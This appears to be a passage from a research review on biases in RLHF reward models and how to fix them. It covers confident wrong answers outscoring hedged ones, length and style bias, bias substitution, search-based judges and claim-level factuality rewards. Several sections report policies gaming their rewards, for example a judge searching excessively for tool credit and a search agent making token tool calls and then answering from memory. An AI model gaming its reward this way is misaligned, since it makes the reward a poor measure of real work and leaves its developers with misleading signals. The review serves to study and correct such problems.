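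They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. They tested five scalar reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was a much older model built on DeBERTa.

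The models mostly reversed the last two places. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, they scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong answer more than half the time. On the mathematics questions, the leading Skywork model did so more than 99% of the time.

Hedging a right answer also made reward models more likely to prefer a wrong one. When Fein and colleagues hedged the right answer and left the wrong one direct, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, to about 44%, which is worse than guessing. The models may have learned this preference from people, who also tend to rate assertive answers more highly.

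The four newer models nearly always scored direct phrasing above hedged phrasing, even on questions where they ranked the wrong answer first. Preferring directness is reasonable when the answer is right, but if directness also raises the reward when the answer is wrong, the policy gets the most reward by never hedging, however uncertain its answer is.

These answers were one sentence long, and the hedge applied to the whole answer. In a long answer, a useful hedge usually applies to one claim, such as a disputed date, and it could affect the total score much less. Fein and colleagues did not test this.

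### Length and style

Length is the bias researchers have studied longest. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on WebGPT's comparisons and two other preference datasets. On the WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure how much of the higher reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. At a given length, the reward rose by 0.02, compared with 0.82 overall. Features other than length therefore accounted for about 2% of the gain on WebGPT, and for 27% and 53% on the other two datasets.

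Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length, rewarding WebGPT answers for coming close to 156 tokens. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained on the learned reward. The judges weren't just choosing longer text, because they preferred the longest of eight answers from the original model only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model pushed the trained model towards more descriptive answers.

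They also tried to remove the length bias by balancing the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the reward model stopped favouring length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had evidently learned little from those comparisons except to prefer longer answers.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varied both the style and the correctness of answers. For the factual part of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote a right answer and a version with errors, and people checked both. GPT-4o then wrote each in three styles: brief, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says it illustrates entanglement. One reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature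 of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

The benchmark also covers mathematics, code and safety. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall, chose the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Some models with lower overall scores did better in that last case. The drop reflects more than style. In the factual part, brief answers averaged 40 tokens and detailed ones between 350 and 490, so a detailed wrong answer could contain more useful information than a brief right one.

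Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. With padding, the old DeBERTa model chose the correct answer 84% of the time instead of 50%. All four newer models chose it less often, with the Allen Institute's model falling from 81% to 56%.

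Two of the models that lost accuracy on padded solutions were also tested on Long-form RewardBench, which is some evidence against the idea that scalar models do well there by favouring length. But one of them, the leading Skywork model, tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and score. The idea remains plausible, because a model can give padded mathematics solutions lower scores and still favour longer answers elsewhere.

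*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared models with people directly, using the double-rewrite method to add each of five features to 100 answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. On average, four scalar reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. They chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The scalar models were also close to people in how often they chose the version that agreed with the user. People preferred that version about 50% of the time, while three generative judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

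Averaged over the five features, the scalar models disagreed with the majority of three human raters in 39.4% of pairs. That figure overstates their errors, because the raters often disagreed with each other. The published agreement rates imply that when there was a clear majority on length, the raters were unanimous only about one time in six. For vagueness, which the researchers rated themselves, they were unanimous more than half the time.

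### Removing a bias

One way to correct a reward model is to add training pairs that penalise the unwanted feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the labels the same. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged.

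Nearly all of this gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.7 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0), and jargon, where it fell by 17.0 points (2.9 to 31.1). Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, which could easily be chance. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for agreement with the user, which could also be chance. The rise for lists makes sense, because the models had already matched people on lists and the new examples taught them to like lists less.

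*Patterning in Practice* keeps the existing training pairs and changes how much each one counts, based on that pair's measured effect on the bias. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.2 points on RM-Bench comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, compared with a gain of 13.2 points from SteerRM, an earlier method. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, which implies the model lost a similar amount on the other comparisons. It also got worse on some safety questions, which the researchers traced to a small class of training pairs.

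Fein and colleagues' repair, mechanistic reward shaping, needs no retraining. A scalar reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, $h$, and computes the score from that list. The researchers average $h$ over a few hundred hedged answers and subtract the average over the same answers without hedges. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$ that stands for hedging. They then remove that direction from every new answer before computing its score:

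$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For instance, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $p = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. The score can no longer depend on the first number. The same method works for padding. The table gives the accuracy each model lost when the right answer was hedged or padded, in percentage points:

| Reward model | Hedging, before | Hedging, after | Padding, before | Padding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
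| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 6.4 |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | −34.2 | −0.8 |

After the hedging repair, the models still scored direct phrasing higher on questions where they ranked the right answer first, and usually scored hedged phrasing higher on the others. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% with the hedging repair and fell to 69.3% with the length repair. When the models with the length repair chose from 64 solutions to mathematics problems, their choice was correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

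The method fails when the unwanted feature is closely tied to useful information. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this rate, but it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or harmed them in other ways.

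Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. During scoring, they fix those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values, so differences in those neurons can't affect the score. But they choose the neurons by correlation, so a neuron that tracks length might also track completeness.

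The gains were small. On RM-Bench comparisons where the wrong answer was more elaborate, the neuron method raised one model's accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered the other's from 49.8% to 49.0%. A plain length penalty raised the same scores to 51.3% and 59.6%, but it lowered accuracy where the right answer was more elaborate. The neuron method mostly avoided that drop. Shinoda and colleagues also used the repaired models to label preference pairs and trained policies on those pairs with DPO. These policies usually won more comparisons judged by a language model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, three of four policies improved and one got worse, all by 1 point or less.

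RM-Bench also compares right and wrong answers written in the same style, so a bias towards elaborate answers favours neither. On those comparisons, the neuron repair raised one model's accuracy from 71.5% to 71.9% and left the other's at 75.7%. Reducing a reward model's reliance on style therefore does not by itself make it better at telling which of two statements is false.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

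Lamparth and colleagues, several of whom also worked on mechanistic reward shaping, argue that repairs like these can shift the problem from one surface feature to another. Surface features are correlated, so a policy that can no longer gain reward through one may exploit another more heavily. They call this reward bias substitution.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of extra length and one for each standard deviation of extra confidence. The policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, because hedging takes up words. If both features are normally distributed and the drift penalty has strength 1, the best policy raises each feature by its own reward minus half the reward for the other. Length and confidence therefore both rise by 0.5 standard deviations. If a developer removes the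 reward for length, length falls to 0.5 standard deviations below its starting level, and confidence rises by 1 instead of 0.5.

With a correlation of zero, confidence would have risen by 1 whether or not the developer removed the reward for length. So the side effect depends on the policy's own answers, which a benchmark of fixed answers does not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases with identical benchmark data but different starting policies. The same repair works cleanly in the first, works but has a side effect in the second, shifts the bias to another feature in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. No score computed from the benchmark data can distinguish the four cases, even if the data include the true quality of every answer.

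Their experiment used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the leading Skywork reward model, with a penalty for each token. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the model probably hadn't lost much knowledge. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

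The experiment shows that a plausible fix can make answers less accurate. It is less clear that this happened because the policy exchanged length for confidence. Confidence rose by only 0.04, which seems too little to explain a 15-point fall in accuracy. The reward model was also one of those that already gave padded answers lower scores in Fein and colleagues' test, so a further penalty may have discouraged useful content. The evidence comes from one small policy and one reward model.

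Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-N selection to retest two published repairs. One adjusts the reward model's scores for length. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within a prompt, the four newer reward models scored shorter answers higher after the adjustment. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. In one case, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points. Mechanistic reward shaping did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

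They recommend testing a repaired reward model by using it to select answers or train a policy, with at least two different starting policies, and then checking how long, confident and correct the answers are and how much they agree with the user. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found none for which confidence had been measured in this way.

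## Reward models that look up evidence before judging

Even a reward model with no bias towards length or confident wording will miss a wrong date if it hasn't learned the right one. A developer can supply the missing facts by giving the model a correct answer to compare with, or by letting it search for evidence. Giving it a correct answer is the simpler way to test how much the missing facts matter, because the model doesn't have to search for them.

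### Judging with a correct answer to hand

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues ran this test on business and finance questions in *No Free Labels* (2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with complete answers, spending about an hour on each. One question was about how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer, failing it if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

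Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect):

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
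| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged well only on questions it could answer itself. Using its own answer as the reference made its judgements better on those questions and worse on the others. With a human-written reference, it judged both kinds of question almost equally well, and the other four judges also improved sharply.

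The reference has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's human-verified answers. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. A developer could therefore have a model write the references and pay people only to check them. Skipping the check would be risky, because 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

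Statistical corrections cannot replace much of this human work either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's biases can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

Krumdick and colleagues' experts designed their questions to have definite answers, so a correct reference is enough to judge a response. A reference helps less when the judge has to compare long explanations. Even with a checked reference, the judges in Fan and colleagues' benchmark of paragraph-length answers often disagreed with people. References are also slow to write. At an hour each, references for the 31,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

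### Adding search to a judge

Search is cheaper than commissioning references, but the judge then has to find and interpret the evidence. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how much search helps on 100 pairs of factual answers, each about five to eight sentences long. GPT-4o mini wrote both answers in each pair. The researchers then put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other.

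Their system splits each answer into claims and, by default, searches the web up to three times for each claim. It then passes the results to a language model, which picks the better answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 81% of the time with this fact-checking system, compared with 63% when a short prompt just asked it for the better answer.

A more detailed prompt that told GPT-4o to write its own answer first improved its accuracy nearly as much, without any searching. With this prompt, GPT-4o got 78% right, and adding the fact-checking system raised this to only 80%. Writing an answer first presumably makes the judge recall the relevant facts before it reads a plausible error. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that a judge's own answer helps when the judge knows the subject. GPT-4o probably knew many of the facts in these pairs, since they concerned subjects such as the Leaning Tower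 of Pisa. Search might help more with obscure facts.

The procedure around the search also matters. When Findeis and colleagues simply gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter, its judgements did not improve, and with a longer prompt it often failed to give a usable verdict. Their full system ran the code on hard programming problems and raised accuracy from 38% to 72%. Running a program often shows whether it works, but the judge still has to interpret the pages a search returns.

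*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, an early reward model with access to tools. The 7-billion-parameter model can use seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, a weather service, Wikipedia and Google. It decides whether to call a tool, reads any result, writes out its reasoning and then outputs a numerical score. On the researchers' own test pairs, Themis averaged 93.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for a scalar reward model built from the same language model without tools.

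Most of that gain came from tools that return a definite result:

| Tool | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100.0% |
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Wikipedia | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google | 72.4% | 64.9% |

Li and colleagues attribute the loss on the Google questions to the mixed sources of the training data, which included Reddit. When they trained a model on the Google questions alone, search raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.1%. The answers in these tests averaged only about 50 tokens. Findeis and colleagues later ran Themis on several of their own datasets, where it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than guessing, though they could not rule out a fault in their set-up.

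Li and colleagues also checked whether Themis used what its tools returned. For questions it had judged correctly, they changed the tool's output, for example from "sunny" to "raining", so that the right answer became the wrong one. Accuracy fell only slightly, which means Themis usually changed its preference to match the new evidence.

### When memory works better than search

RewardAgent adds fact-checking to an ordinary scalar reward model. In Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), *Agentic Reward Modeling*, the total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

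$$r(x,y) = \lambda \, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the scalar model's score, and each $a_i$ is one checker's score. There are two checkers: one checks facts, and the other checks whether the answer follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. A language model reads the prompt and chooses the set $A_x$ of checkers to run. The weights $\lambda$ and $w_i$ set how much each score counts, and Peng and colleagues set them all to 1.

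The fact-checker checks only the facts on which the two answers differ, to save searches. If two accounts of penicillin contain 40 claims each and share 20, it checks at most 40 claims instead of 60. It writes queries about the differences, gathers evidence from Google or from the language model's memory, and gives each answer a 0 or a 1.

Using GPT-4o mini for these steps, with evidence from memory, raised average accuracy across three benchmarks from 56.5% for the scalar model alone to 72.5%. With evidence from Google instead, the average was 70.3%, and accuracy on the knowledge questions in the JudgeBench benchmark fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading material. Some of the change may be chance, because switching to Google also moved two sets of instruction-following scores, which search should have barely affected,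 by about 11 points in opposite directions.

The step-by-step procedure seems to have mattered more than the source of evidence. When Peng and colleagues replaced the fact-checker with a single request to score the answer, accuracy on the JudgeBench questions fell to 52.9%, close to chance.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that search can also make newer models less accurate. Four models estimated statistics, including some from health and personality surveys, with and without web access. Search gave the better estimate only 39.8% of the time and more than doubled Claude Sonnet's median error. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at the low reasoning setting used, seemed to benefit, and its improvement was not statistically significant. The result supports the idea that search mainly helps a model that lacks the knowledge, although estimating a number is different from judging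 an answer.

### How OpenReward learns to search

The tests above used short answers or familiar facts. Hu and colleagues designed OpenReward for longer answers on more specialised subjects. They trained this generative judge from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Given a question and two answers, it can pause its reasoning to search an index of Wikipedia, scientific papers from arXiv or medical papers from PubMed. With the results added to its context, it continues reasoning, searches again, or chooses one of the answers. Its instructions are to try a different query when a search fails and to stop searching after two failures.

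To train this judge, Hu and colleagues automatically generated labelled pairs of long answers, without any human labels. A language model read a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or a scientific paper, and wrote a question about it. The same model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it. The researchers labelled the answer written with the document as better. This produced about 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

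Hu and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO, sampling five attempts at each comparison. The reward for an attempt is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \text{sign}(R_{\text{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

$R_{\text{EM}}$ (EM stands for exact match) is 1 if the judge's final choice matches the label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the judge chose a suitable search tool and 0 if it chose an unsuitable one. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The factor $\text{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})$ is 1 after a correct choice and 0 otherwise, so choosing a suitable tool raises the reward only when the final choice is correct. The total reward is 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a correct one, and 1.5 for a correct one made after a search with a suitable tool.

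Suppose two of the five attempts search suitably and choose correctly, one chooses correctly without searching, and two choose wrongly. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.68. GRPO gives the two correct attempts that searched an advantage of +1.03, the correct attempt without a search +0.29, and the wrong ones −1.18. Choosing correctly therefore raises the advantage most, and also searching suitably raises it further.

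The balance changes when the judge finds a comparison easy. If all five attempts are correct and three of them searched, the reward is 1.5 for those three and 1 for the other two. The attempts that searched then get +0.82, and those that didn't get −1.22. So on easy comparisons, training teaches the judge to search whether or not it needs to. Such cases become common as the judge improves. If each attempt were right 91% of the time, independently, all five would be right 62% of the time.

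Hu and colleagues tried three other versions of the reward:

- Without $R_{\text{tool}}$, the judge became lazy. It wrote less, avoided searching and chose directly, and its performance dropped noticeably.
- Without the factor $\text{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})$, the judge could earn credit for a suitable search even when its verdict was wrong. It began to search excessively, in testing as well as in training.
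- Doubling $\lambda$ to 1 made no statistically significant difference. The paper gives average accuracies of 89.6% and 86.9% for this comparison, but neither matches its main result of 91.3%, so a gap of a few points between versions may mean little.

Even with the factor in place, the reward does not check whether the search found anything relevant or whether the verdict depended on it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes the same weakness in a reward for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The agent needs at least two successful tool calls to earn a positive reward, but it can make them and then answer from memory. The reward doesn't prevent this, so the developers look for it in the agent's transcripts. They had also removed a bonus for correctly formatted final answers after the agent learned to earn it by guessing without searching.

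### What OpenReward's accuracy measures

On its own three test sets, OpenReward did far better than larger general-purpose models:

| Judge | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with search | 77.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 53.0% |
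| RM-R1, no search | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| RM-R1, further trained on the same pairs, no search | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

RM-R1 is a generative judge of the same size that reasons before choosing but cannot search. Search alone raised GPT-4o's average by nearly 9 points and DeepSeek's by less than 2. Unlike GPT-4o and DeepSeek, OpenReward had also been trained on thousands of pairs made the same way as the test pairs. Its lead over them therefore reflects both its search skills and its training on such pairs.

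DeepSeek's 33% on the medical questions is a reason to doubt the labels, which Hu and colleagues based on the assumption that the document always helps. A judge that merely lacked medical knowledge would get about 50%, but DeepSeek preferred the answer written without the document two times out of three. Perhaps those answers read better, or perhaps many of them really were better. A capable model can answer a common medical question well from memory, and giving it one paper may make it focus too much on that paper.

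The way the researchers made the pairs also gives the judge a shortcut. In both training and testing, the preferred answer is the one written with the source, so a judge can score well by detecting how each answer was produced. One sample pair in the paper concerns a method for classifying French literary texts. Answer A begins with a disclaimer that "the provided information does not discuss" the method and that the answer will rely on general knowledge, while Answer B names the research competition in which the method was used. A reader who knows nothing about the subject could guess which answer was written with the source.

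The further-trained version of RM-R1 helps show how much such clues can help a judge. It learned from the same pairs without searching and reached 68.0%, 18 points above chance, while OpenReward was 41 points above chance. The labels are therefore partly predictable without looking anything up, but the clues RM-R1 learned are not enough to explain OpenReward's score. Some of the 23-point gap could come from the models' different starting points, because RM-R1 had already been trained as a judge, whereas OpenReward started from an ordinary instruction-following model.

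Even with identical starting points, the comparison would not rule out a shortcut that uses search. OpenReward's three indexes cover the collections the questions came from. If a search finds the source document, or one much like it, the judge can choose whichever answer resembles it more. This is sensible when the document is reliable and the other answer contains made-up claims, but it would penalise a true answer based on a different source. It would also be of little help when both writers had searched the web, as agents that write research reports do.

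Hu and colleagues' main example of a successful judgement, on a question about foreign influences on Romanian culture, doesn't settle whether searching helps. OpenReward searches Wikipedia and finds the results consistent with answer A. It then picks A for being more detailed and specific, which its output had already mentioned before the search. In a broader check, three volunteers rated judgements on 30 cases from each of five datasets, on a scale from 1 to 3. For factuality, they gave OpenReward 2.83 and RM-R1 1.73. This is modest evidence that OpenReward's reasoning is more accurate, but it does not isolate the effect of searching.

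Two further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could alter the retrieved passages, as Li and colleagues did with Themis, and see whether the verdicts change. They could also give the document to the writers of both answers and plant an error in one answer, so that how the answers were produced would no longer reveal the label.

### Results outside the training domains

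OpenReward's lead nearly disappears on other benchmarks. It averaged 78.5% on PandaLM and RewardBench, while RRM-7B, a judge of the same size that doesn't search, averaged 78.1%. OpenReward was slightly ahead on PandaLM and slightly behind on RewardBench. It matched RRM-7B with much less training data (27,000 pairs, compared with 420,000). But the answers in RewardBench are short, and many of its questions don't depend on outside facts, so we can learn little from the result about how well OpenReward judges long factual answers.

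Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward to choose preference pairs for DPO training. They trained two small Qwen models and tested them on TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro (a set of multiple-choice academic questions) and TriviaQA. The table gives average accuracy:

| Policy | Before DPO | Pairs chosen by RM-R1 | Pairs chosen by OpenReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 37.6% | 38.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.9% | 47.1% | 48.0% |

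The gains over RM-R1 are about one point. The 7-billion-parameter policy did not improve on TriviaQA, the test that most directly measures factual recall. None of the three tests requires a long answer, so it is unclear whether a policy trained with OpenReward would write more accurate long answers.

Peng and colleagues found that RewardAgent improved factual accuracy more when it labelled answers sampled from the policy. The policy scored 54.8% on TriviaQA before DPO. Training on pairs chosen by the scalar model alone lowered this to 51.6%, while training on RewardAgent's pairs raised it to 55.3%. Fact-checking therefore mainly prevented a loss. RewardAgent uses the language model's memory by default, so this gain probably did not depend on search.

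### Missing evidence, old evidence and cost

A search-based judge cannot confirm facts newer than its index. OpenReward searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it could not have confirmed the 2025 box-office figure for *Ne Zha 2* that other judges wrongly called fabricated. An outdated page, such as one on a medical topic, could also be worse than no page, because wrong references in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment lowered agreement well below the level with no reference.

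When a search finds nothing, the judge has to decide whether the claim is false or just hard to confirm. Treating unconfirmed claims as false will discourage the policy from including obscure but true details, while accepting them means the policy can invent details that nobody can check. Leung and colleagues found that even when the search finds a relevant page, judges wrongly reject some claims that the page supports.

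Length adds to the difficulty. Hu and colleagues trained OpenReward on prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and two research reports of 3,000 tokens each would exceed that before the judge had searched for anything. If each answer makes 40 claims, a judge that runs only a few searches also has to choose which of the 80 to check. Findeis and colleagues' system checks every claim, but with up to three searches per claim, comparing the two answers could take 240 searches.

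OpenReward would need many more searches in reinforcement learning. It chooses between two answers without scoring either, so a developer who wanted to rank eight answers to a prompt by comparing every pair would need 28 comparisons. At three searches per comparison, 31,000 prompts would take about 2.6 million searches. A developer could reduce the number by comparing fewer pairs or reusing search results. Hu and colleagues used OpenReward only to select data for DPO, where it has to judge each pair only once.

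Later work on judges that gather evidence goes beyond single text sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) covers reward models for agents whose answers draw on several sources. *ARM-Thinker* extends the approach to images with a reward model that can crop a picture or retrieve a document page before judging.

Some developers still avoid the problem by training on questions with known answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for teaching a model to search the web. An answer that exactly matches the reference gets 1. Any other answer gets 0 if it is longer than both 150 characters (the unit appears to be characters) and 4.5 times the length of the reference. A judge then decides whether each remaining answer is equivalent to the reference, using examples that show it how to reject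 hedged answers. This suits questions with short answers, but a 500-word account of penicillin would fail the length check unless the reference was longer than about 110 words.

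## Training models on rewards that check each claim

A judge that compares two long answers has to weigh dozens of claims at once. A developer can instead split each answer into claims, check them one at a time, and combine the results into a score. Calculating this score doesn't require a second answer or a reference answer, so the developer can use it directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

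### From an answer to a score

Claim-checking has four steps. A language model extracts the claims from an answer, a search retrieves evidence for each one, a language model labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and a formula combines the labels.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known method of checking each claim, which they designed to measure chatbots' accuracy, not to train them. They asked chatbots for biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so marking whole sentences as right or wrong would have lost much of the detail. Wikipedia supported about 58% of the claims, and this share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

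Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the labelling. Their best automatic checkers estimated each chatbot's average score to within about two percentage points. A checker could estimate averages well even if it often misjudged single claims. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a small Llama model did, but its averages were often further off. It mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, while the Llama model's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. Errors that cancel out do not distort a chatbot's average, but in training each answer receives its own reward, so the accuracy of individual verdicts matters much more.

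SAFE, a 2024 method, extended the approach beyond biographies. It searches Google, rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, and drops claims it rates as irrelevant. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that SAFE was slow, extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number", and sometimes dropped claims that were worth checking. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what each pronoun refers to. In 93% of comparisons, annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's, although the researchers had run SAFE without its relevance step to save time and money.

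| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | All | All, rewritten to stand alone | Only verifiable ones |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Off-topic claims | Human checkers set them aside, but the automatic version has no such label | A separate step drops them | Count like any others |

When annotators checked 320 claims against VeriScore's search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Song and colleagues merged the last two groups under the label "unsupported", so a claim with that label is usually one that the search failed to settle.

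If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

An answer can get perfect precision by making one safe claim. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also calculate recall at $K$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and combine the two into a score called F1 at $K$:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

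If $K$ is 50, the penicillin answer with 39 true claims out of 40 has a precision of 0.975, a recall of 0.78, and an F1 of 0.87. An answer with five claims, all true, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18.

Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models make in response to that kind of prompt. This recall counts supported claims whether or not the reader needs them. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the succession but not how she regained it. Adding facts about Tudor clothing would raise its recall as much as adding the missing explanation.

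### Five methods and their published gains

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five methods that train models to be more factual. Three check the claims in long answers, and the other two were designed mainly for short questions.

The earliest of these studies, *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), began with a pilot in which more accurate training examples made a model less accurate. Giving Llama 2 7B retrieved documents raised the precision of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer those biographies to the ones it wrote unaided, but its precision without documents fell to 23.5%. The retrieved facts were probably new to the model, so the training taught it to make claims beyond what it had learned. Precision reached 41.6% when the model wrote both answers in each pair unaided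 and the researchers used FActScore to choose the better one.

The full method, FLAME, applies this lesson to Llama 2 70B. The model first learns from its own answers to factual prompts and from human answers to other prompts. It then trains with DPO on two kinds of preference pair, one chosen for following instructions and the other for factual precision. Ordinary DPO, which uses only the first kind, increased the average number of wrong claims per biography from 27 to 35. With FLAME, the average was 28.5, and the number of correct claims was slightly higher than with ordinary DPO.

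*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) also labels single sentences, which helps identify which part of an answer earned the reward. It uses KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each text instead of a pair of texts. An answer counts as good if its F1 at 100 exceeds 0.75, and a sentence counts as good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. If the penicillin answer says that the policeman recovered, that sentence gets a bad label even if the whole answer gets a good one. Huang and Chen sampled new answers from the improved model before each of three rounds of training.

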